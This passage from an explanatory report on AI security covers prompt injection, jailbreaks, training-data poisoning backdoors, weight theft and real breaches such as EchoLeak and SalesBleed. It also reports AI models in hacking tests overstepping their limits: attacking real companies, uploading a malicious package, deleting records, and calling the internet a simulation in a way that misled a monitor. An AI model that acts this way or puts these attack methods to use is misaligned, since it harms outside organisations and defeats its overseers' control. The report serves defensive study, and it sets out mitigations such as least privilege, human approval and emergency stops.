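| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads while working for someone else | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The attacker's own conversation with the model | The model helps with something it should refuse |
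| Data poisoning | Some of the data the model learns from | The model misbehaves later, sometimes only after a trigger |
| Data extraction | Questions to the model | The model reveals private text from its training data |
| Weight theft | An account or machine with access to the model's file | The thief gets a complete copy |

### Inputs altered to cause errors

Researchers were studying attacks that alter a model's input years before chatbots became popular. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model mistakes one object for another. One reason is that image models rely on statistical patterns that happened to separate their training examples, and some of these patterns mean nothing to a human eye. An image may also contain a million values, and imperceptible changes to each one can add up to alter the model's answer if they all push its score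 in the same direction.

Some security products use machine learning to sort malicious files from harmless ones. An attacker may be able to alter a malicious file so that it does the same thing but the model passes it as safe. Training the model on altered examples makes it more resistant to similar alterations, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

### Why prompt injection is so hard to fix

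A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In an email assistant, that stream contains standing instructions from the company behind the product, the user's request, and the emails. The model predicts what should come next from all of this together. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the model has to interpret those marks along with everything else, and nothing forces it to treat an email purely as information.

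In direct prompt injection, a user types text that conflicts with the company's instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts text where the model will read it, and the user may never see it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

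#### The comparison with databases

Many programmers think of prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website copies whatever a visitor types into a form straight into one of these commands. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there.

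Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the order with a gap where the visitor's entry belongs, and sends the entry separately. The database treats that entry only as a value, even if it is valid SQL.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because language models have no equivalent of this fix. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injected text, train the model to give it less weight, or label it more clearly. These methods all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one, so David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem.

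The comparison can do harm if it leads a company to buy a supposed fix and then give its agent more authority. David C advises caution about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and about filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but an organisation using a language model can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

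Even perfect labels on every piece of text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the supplier's instructions, or to do what a manager's email asks. The agent then has to work out which of those instructions the user would approve of. Employees have the same problem when a caller claims that the boss has authorised a payment, and they sometimes get it wrong too.

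David C fears that as companies build language models into most of their products, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by his account it peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare. There may be no equally effective fix for attacks on language models.

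### How often people can hijack an agent

Some of the best public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. In a further test with a selection of the attacks, models broke the rules on 20 to 60% of the behaviours after one attempt, and most models did so on close to 100% after ten.

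*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with AISI and several AI developers. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email, fixing a program or using a website. The participant could write one piece of the outside text that the agent would read, and had to use it to make the agent do something specific and harmful.

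In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign that anything was wrong. This condition is realistic because most users look only at the final answer. Many products also log the agent's actions, but the log is usually too long and complicated for a person to check. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker succeeds if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

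The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was higher for agents that used specialised tools (4.8%) than for those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so it looks less secure when measured by scenario than by attempt. Successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so the people attacking the stronger models were not running out of ideas.

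#### Why the average can mislead

The competition suggests that a 0.5% success rate is closer to a few attacks working very well and the rest hardly ever working than to every attack having a tiny chance. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a selection of successful attacks on their original targets, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. An attacker who tests many attacks in private and uses only the best one could therefore succeed much more often than the average.

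The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. The selection included only 44 of these attacks, so the percentages are fairly rough. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Different companies' models evidently share some weaknesses, so switching suppliers may not help much against a good attack.

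More capable models are not reliably more secure. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak relationship that could easily be chance (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3), though thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more. Of the repeated attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

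Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Their reason is that participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers would usually have to guess. But the rates are averages over people with very different levels of skill, and they include rough first tries as well as finished attacks, so an expert with the same information could probably do better. Most of the models also ran without the extended reasoning that many of them can use. Kimi K2 resisted the repeated attacks slightly better with reasoning, failing 30% of the time instead of 35%.

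#### Results for newer models

Developers publish more recent results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Several of the tests below differ in design, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% with 1 attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
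| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so persistence helps attackers a lot. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but more than 99% after a hundred. The gap at a hundred attempts is probably because some targets resisted however often the attacker tried, while others failed after a few attempts.

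Opus 5's result in the browser is much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, if the true attack success rate were 1%, 129 scenarios would produce no successes about 27% of the time, and attackers can look for situations Anthropic didn't test. When Anthropic tested an earlier browser agent, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each task. It concluded that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

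OpenAI now tests its models with an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained this attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. It did so partly because its latest models had become too good for the usual robustness tests to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). But indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time.

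GPT-6 Sol, a later model, had a similar gap. Cross gives its failure rate as 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones, though the indirect figure comes from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. But both models failed far more often against attacks in text that agents collected from elsewhere than against attacks typed by users.

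At a success rate of 2.87%, an attacker whose malicious email reached agents at 100 companies could expect to succeed at about three of them. If all the companies used the same model and the attacker had tested the email on it beforehand, the number could be much higher. Published rates can also go out of date quickly, because defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

All of this is consistent with Opus 5's improvement. David C claims that nobody can guarantee a language model will keep instructions and data apart, while the tests measure how often it fails to. A low failure rate may be good enough for an agent that summarises news. For an agent that can make payments, the average over a test's attacks is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker needs to find only one text that works.

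#### Effects that spread or persist

An injection can affect more than the agent that first reads it. In simulated environments, OpenAI's red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, found texts that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal. According to Cross, the agent also copied the text into its email replies, files and workplace chat messages. Other agents could then read those copies. Cross also mentions research in which an injection planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it remained in later sessions. Removing the original text would not undo either effect.

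### Getting round a model's refusals

In jailbreaking, the attacker is the model's own user, whereas prompt injection usually uses someone else's text to make the model act against its user's interests. A company can guard against prompt injection by keeping strangers' text away from an agent that handles payments. The developer of a public chatbot can't block jailbreaking in the same way, because the chatbot has to accept text from the public.

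Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer them. The training contains a limited number of examples, so the model may not refuse a harmful request written in a form unlike any of them. A model also has to judge people's purposes from what they write, and they can lie. If the developer makes the model refuse more readily, it will refuse to help more legitimate users, as Hugging Face found in July.

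OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. Testing long exchanges matters because a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreak attempts and for conversations with several turns.

Developers can also put a filter outside the model, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5. A filter is easier to update than a large model, so a developer can respond quickly to a newly discovered attack. But many filters are AI models too, and attackers can look for wording that the filters miss. A filter also protects only the copies that the developer runs, not open-weight models that others have downloaded.

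### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds text that teaches the model something harmful. The most worrying version creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

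Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning larger models, which train on more data, would take more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

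The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times in case one run was a fluke.

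With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 meant that the output had noticeably deteriorated, and in the successful attacks it rose by more than 200. Because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, their share of the largest model's training data was:

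250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model with the standard amount of data, the share was 0.0035%. If the attack's success depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, or roughly 5,400. It needed fewer, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the greater amount of clean text.

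#### Other backdoors

Gibberish is a nuisance, but it would not help someone steal data, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who didn't know the exact trigger would be unlikely to find it by guessing.

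They then poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. This time the backdoor made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, so an attacker might have to infiltrate one of them instead of publishing on the web. Researchers know less about how practical that would be.

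#### What the experiments leave open

Continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. Later training might therefore remove some backdoors by accident, but developers can't rely on this.

Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough to poison one. An attacker would also need those documents to get past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive later safety training. The experiments are strong evidence that a growing dataset does not dilute poison until it is harmless, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could put a useful backdoor into a leading commercial model.

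A developer who discovers poisoned documents can delete them from the dataset, but this doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without them. For a large model, that is far more expensive than installing a patch, and it works only if the developer has found all the documents that caused the problem.

### Private data and stolen models

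Training can also make a model memorise text, because reproducing a passage exactly is one way to predict it well. Passages that appear many times in the data are more likely to be memorised. An attacker who asks the right questions may then recover private details, such as a person's address. Developers can remove personal information before training and block some answers afterwards, but it is hard to prove that a model no longer contains a piece of information. An agent can also reveal a document it has just read, but a company can prevent this separate type of leak by not giving the agent the document.

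To steal a whole model, a thief needs its weights. Preventing this is mostly a matter of ordinary security, since the thief has to break into a computer or find a dishonest employee. OpenAI's measures for GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Once someone has stolen the weights, the developer has no more control over them than over a downloaded open model.

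Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This method is called distillation, and developers use it themselves to make smaller, cheaper models. The copy is usually worse than the original, but the copier needs only customer accounts, and each question may look normal. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an announcement from 30 September 2026 that the company had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign.

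Weight theft would be particularly serious for a model like Mythos or Astra, because it would end the head start that restricted access gives defenders. It would also make the model's other weaknesses easier to exploit. The thief could test any number of prompt injections on the stolen copy without the developer noticing, then use the most reliable ones against the developer's customers.

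## What has gone wrong with AI systems in use, and what limits the damage?

Security researchers have shown several times that text from a stranger can make a company's AI system leak confidential data. There is still little public evidence of attackers doing the same. In the clearest break-in of autumn 2026, attackers exploited the software that connected AI assistants to a company's services, apparently without misleading a model. AI models also broke into real companies' systems during security tests that year, although nobody had attacked the models. Organisations can limit the damage in all these cases by restricting what an AI agent can reach and do, but most restrictions make the agent less useful.

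### A leak through Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams, and can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this information by emailing the user. The user didn't have to click on anything. The leak happened when the user later asked Copilot a question and Copilot read the outsider's email while preparing the answer.

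*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that failed. One filter did not recognise the email as a prompt injection, and another did not remove an outgoing link from Copilot's answer. The third protection limited which websites the app would contact, but the data could leave through an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. The fix took four months, much longer than the nine days it took to patch Copy Fail. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so the fix protected every customer at once without anyone having to install it. Hosted AI products can therefore avoid the slow rollout of patches that leaves many machines exposed to ordinary flaws.

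*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to cause a concrete data leak in a commercial AI system. But only researchers are known to have caused such a leak, and Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. That is fairly reassuring, though a real leak could have gone unnoticed because the victim would have seen at most something like a broken image.

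### Three flaws in a business agent platform

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and sales, and its Agentforce platform lets them build AI agents that work with those records. Many companies also have a public web form that turns each enquiry into a new record, so an outsider can get text to an agent without having an account.

Researchers have used public forms against Agentforce at least three times. Noma Security reported the first flaw, ForcedLeak, in July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4. Salesforce then restricted agents to trusted web addresses and took back an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed prompt injection flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both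 companies patched them (OECD, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, 2026).

Zenity Labs reported the third set of flaws, SalesBleed, in June 2026. SalesBleed got past the control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. The researchers' text made an agent send out company names and deal sizes. Similar text could have made it send anything its search tool could reach, typically including customer accounts and contacts. Salesforce finished its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings in September.

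Salesforce fixed SalesBleed by blocking the route the data took out, much as it had done with ForcedLeak. This makes a leak harder, but the model can still treat text in a record as an instruction, so a researcher who finds another route can cause another leak. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports Zenity's warning that the same could happen with any agent that reads outsiders' records, has access to sensitive data, and can show links or images to its users.

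### Attacks on the software around the model

Researchers at Varonis found a more conventional flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. Someone with basic editing permission could add malicious code to one chatbot, read its conversations and steal login details. All the chatbots in a project ran in the same environment, so whoever controlled one could control the rest. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). The need for editing permission made the flaw harder for outsiders to exploit than EchoLeak, but it could have exposed many chatbots at once.

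Attackers broke into Mittwald CM Service, a German web hosting company, through a server that let customers connect their AI assistants to the company's platform for managing websites. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Martin (2026) reported in November, in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, that the attackers exploited a flaw in the server, compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

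The flaw may have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software, which other companies also use. The attackers first tested the flaw in October, while companies around the world were hurrying to patch unrelated flaws. Mittwald believes the attackers used AI, but the only evidence it gave is that some of their steps were just seconds apart.

The Mittwald case is stronger evidence of real harm than EchoLeak or SalesBleed, because the company has confirmed the break-in and counted the affected projects. But it is weak evidence about prompt injection. A connector that manages customers' websites needs broad permissions, and an attacker who takes it over gets those permissions without having to manipulate a model.

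Companies can also lose data through the services that run AI models for them. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and login details as bait. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the login details, according to the security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence that intruders had compromised some providers and that some companies on AI model marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without permission. An employee who pastes a password into an AI service may therefore expose it even if the model works perfectly.

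### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

In one of the few public examples of prompt injection in actual use, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). In December 2026 the company said it would stop sending them. A company may have good reasons to detect automated abuse of its services, but a legitimate customer's agent could have received the same requests.

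*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents in this way. They may also find agents that their owners have left open to the internet. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. Anyone who takes control of one gets access to whatever files, passwords and internal systems it can use. The scan did not measure how many of these agents had been broken into.

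### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were carrying out tasks their testers had given them. These cases differ from prompt injection because no outsider had tampered with the models or their instructions.

The first disclosure came on 21 July, when OpenAI said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the same incident affected four other public services. According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered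 three companies' systems.

Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three incidents this check found. In August the company discovered a fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for Claude to examine more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

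#### What Anthropic's models did

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside company. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
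- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organisations, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

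In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Its models had regularly called the internet a simulation, and the company took this as a sign that they believed it. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and identified two problems in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

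The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. When researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. They also restarted the model partway through and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

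The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal model tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later changed its mind and stopped the attack, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

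Anthropic was judging its own models, but its second account is less favourable to them than its first. Anthropic has also given METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic employees for an independent investigation.

#### How much was the test set-up to blame?

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. That is probably true of its own incidents, but a case at AISI is harder to blame on a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious, an attempted attack through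 an open-source project, failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time, so the 30% figure may not be a good guide to what they would do on the real internet.

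Ordinary users are less likely to see such behaviour, because they rarely ask a model to carry out a cyberattack and the public versions have safeguards. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards caught two of them but missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated references to a simulation misled the monitor, because a monitor that relies on a model's own explanation can make the same mistake as the model.

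### Six protections for an email assistant

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several of these incidents. It covers agents that outsiders mislead and agents that go wrong on their own, because in both cases the damage depends on what the agent can do.

If an assistant reads an employee's email and can send replies, an outsider could send a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. The table lists six protections, what each would prevent, and its drawbacks for the employee or the company.

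| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: the assistant can read one mailbox and nothing else | It can't forward contracts or payroll files stored elsewhere | It can't find a document that a reply needs |
| Separation: the part that reads outsiders' text can't send anything | The hidden text can't directly trigger a message | The assistant can't simply do what a customer's email asks |
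| Human approval: the employee confirms each message | The files leave only if the employee overlooks the problem | Checking takes time, and replies wait while the employee is away |
| Isolation: the assistant can contact only the mail server and its AI model | It can't send data to a website or attack other machines | It can't open a link or look up a train time |
| Logging: the company records what the assistant reads and does | Nothing immediately, but staff can find out what leaked | Staff have to review and protect a log full of private messages |
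| Emergency stop: staff can cut off the assistant | It can't send any more harmful messages | Its legitimate work stops too |

#### Limiting what the assistant can reach

The NCSC advises organisations first to decide how much independence an agent needs, then to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent that logs in as an employee can use everything the employee can, and investigators may be unable to tell which of them sent a message.

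Access can also be limited by time. If the mailbox contains 20,000 messages, of which 1,000 arrived in the past month, an assistant that can read only those 1,000 could leak at most 5% of the mailbox. The employee would have to search for anything older themselves.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC also wants passwords and digital keys to expire as soon as is practical. It suggests that a separate program could add them to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees them. A misled assistant could then still misuse the mailbox while connected, but it couldn't give the password to someone else.

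#### Keeping strangers' text away from the power to act

A model can't reliably tell instructions from data, but a company can limit the damage from mistakes by dividing the work. One model reads incoming mail but has no tools. It can only choose a label from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "meeting request", and perhaps fill in a date. An ordinary program then uses the label to select the next step. Text hidden in an email may cause the wrong label, but the label and date can't carry an order to forward files.

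This works well for sorting email but badly for answering it, because a useful reply depends on what the sender wrote. A compromise is to let the assistant reply only to the sender and see only their conversation. A malicious sender could then extract little that they don't already have. But the assistant would be unable to check the employee's calendar or use another conversation to answer a question.

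Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external email separate from internal documents and the user's request. They acknowledge that this makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant information. They also suggest labelling outside text, which would reduce Copilot's usefulness less, but the model may still misread the labels.

#### Asking a person first

The NCSC distinguishes between a person who approves an action in advance and one who watches and can intervene. For email, approval is safer because an employee can't reliably recall a message once the assistant has sent it.

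If the assistant writes 40 messages a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the employee spends ten minutes a day approving them. A company could require approval only for messages that have attachments or go to new recipients. If there are four of these a day, checking takes one minute, but a harmful message without an attachment could be sent to an existing contact unchecked.

Suppose that 3% of malicious emails mislead the assistant, and the employee notices 90% of the harmful messages that result. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies would then succeed at three, instead of 30 without this check. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because people check less carefully after approving hundreds of harmless messages. The approval screen also needs to show the actual recipient and attachments, since a misled assistant might describe them wrongly.

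Requiring approval for outgoing messages would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the app displayed Copilot's answer, not through an email. A company therefore has to find every way information can leave, including ones that don't look like actions.

#### Containing mistakes and escapes

The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks they can use. It recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. Turner describes four levels of network restriction, from unlimited access to no outside connection. The strictest level protects an email assistant less than it protects most agents, because the assistant can still send information out by email.

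A list of approved connections doesn't protect a system if a service on the list can be misused, as EchoLeak showed, and SalesBleed bypassed Salesforce's list of trusted addresses altogether. An agent may also find a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's models did. The NCSC therefore advises using several layers of isolation and checking them regularly. The Dialogflow flaw is a good reason to separate agents from each other as well, so that a problem with one doesn't spread to all.

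Written limits help, but they can't replace technical ones. Opus 4.7 responded when researchers made it clearer that an attack was unauthorised, while Mythos 5 often continued despite evidence that it was attacking real systems. An agent can also lose instructions when it shortens its record of a long task, so the NCSC suggests repeating the most important ones.

#### Noticing a problem and stopping it

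An organisation needs to be able to examine an agent's actions as they happen and afterwards. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts and separate records of its network traffic and access to other systems, ideally in a form nobody can alter. The separate records matter because the agent's own account may be misleading.

A company's logs may also be incomplete when the agent runs on a supplier's servers. In a test called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. The agent leaked data from the inbox every time they repeated the test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data left from the AI service rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. A company that buys a hosted assistant should therefore ask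 the supplier what it logs and who can see the logs.

Good records are of limited use if nobody checks them in time. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident for about seven months before finding the problem. Mittwald's intruders had access for eight days. The NCSC suggests running new agents only during office hours at first, when people can watch them, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

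It also says an organisation must always be able to "pull the plug". This may require closing the program and cutting off the agent's access to the network and the AI model. Staff would also cancel the email assistant's access to the mailbox. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that an agent also needs a way to stop by itself and report that a task is impossible, instead of looking for another way to finish it.

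### Which abilities are worth giving up?

Zenity's three ingredients are a useful check on the finished design. The email assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send information out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of leak, but an assistant that can't read strangers' messages or private mail would be of little use to most employees. It usually makes more sense to remove its ability to send, so that the assistant writes drafts and the employee checks and sends them. The app must also avoid loading outside content when it displays the assistant's answers.

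This arrangement still wouldn't stop hidden text from making the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summaries. Someone who relies on those summaries for legal deadlines or medical results would need to check the inbox as well.

Official advice differs on how strictly to limit AI agents. In May 2026, six security agencies from five countries published joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It warns against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and says organisations should ideally use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. That would rule out using them on most office mailboxes. The NCSC, which helped write that guidance, is less strict in its August advice. It says organisations can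 decide how much risk they will accept, then add controls wherever the possible harm exceeds that level. This is more realistic for the many companies whose assistants already read their email, but it works only if they know what those assistants can access.

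## Are the weaknesses of AI models the danger least prepared for?

By most measures, the weaknesses of AI models are the danger least prepared for. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, the main US standards are still drafts, and it is often unclear who should act when someone misleads an AI agent. But the largest known losses come from ordinary intrusions, many of which the victims could have prevented with decades-old defences.

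### Five checks

A country or company is better prepared for a danger if a remedy exists, the risk can be measured, people share a record of flaws and incidents, someone is responsible for acting, and the work has money and staff. The table applies these five checks to each of the three ways AI affects cybersecurity. In the middle column, the danger is that an AI system misses an intruder or damages what it is supposed to protect.

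| Check | Attackers using AI | AI used for defence | Attacks on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known remedy | Usually, because most attacks so far use familiar weaknesses | Partial: staff can limit what the AI may change | Partial: companies can limit the damage but can't remove the weakness |
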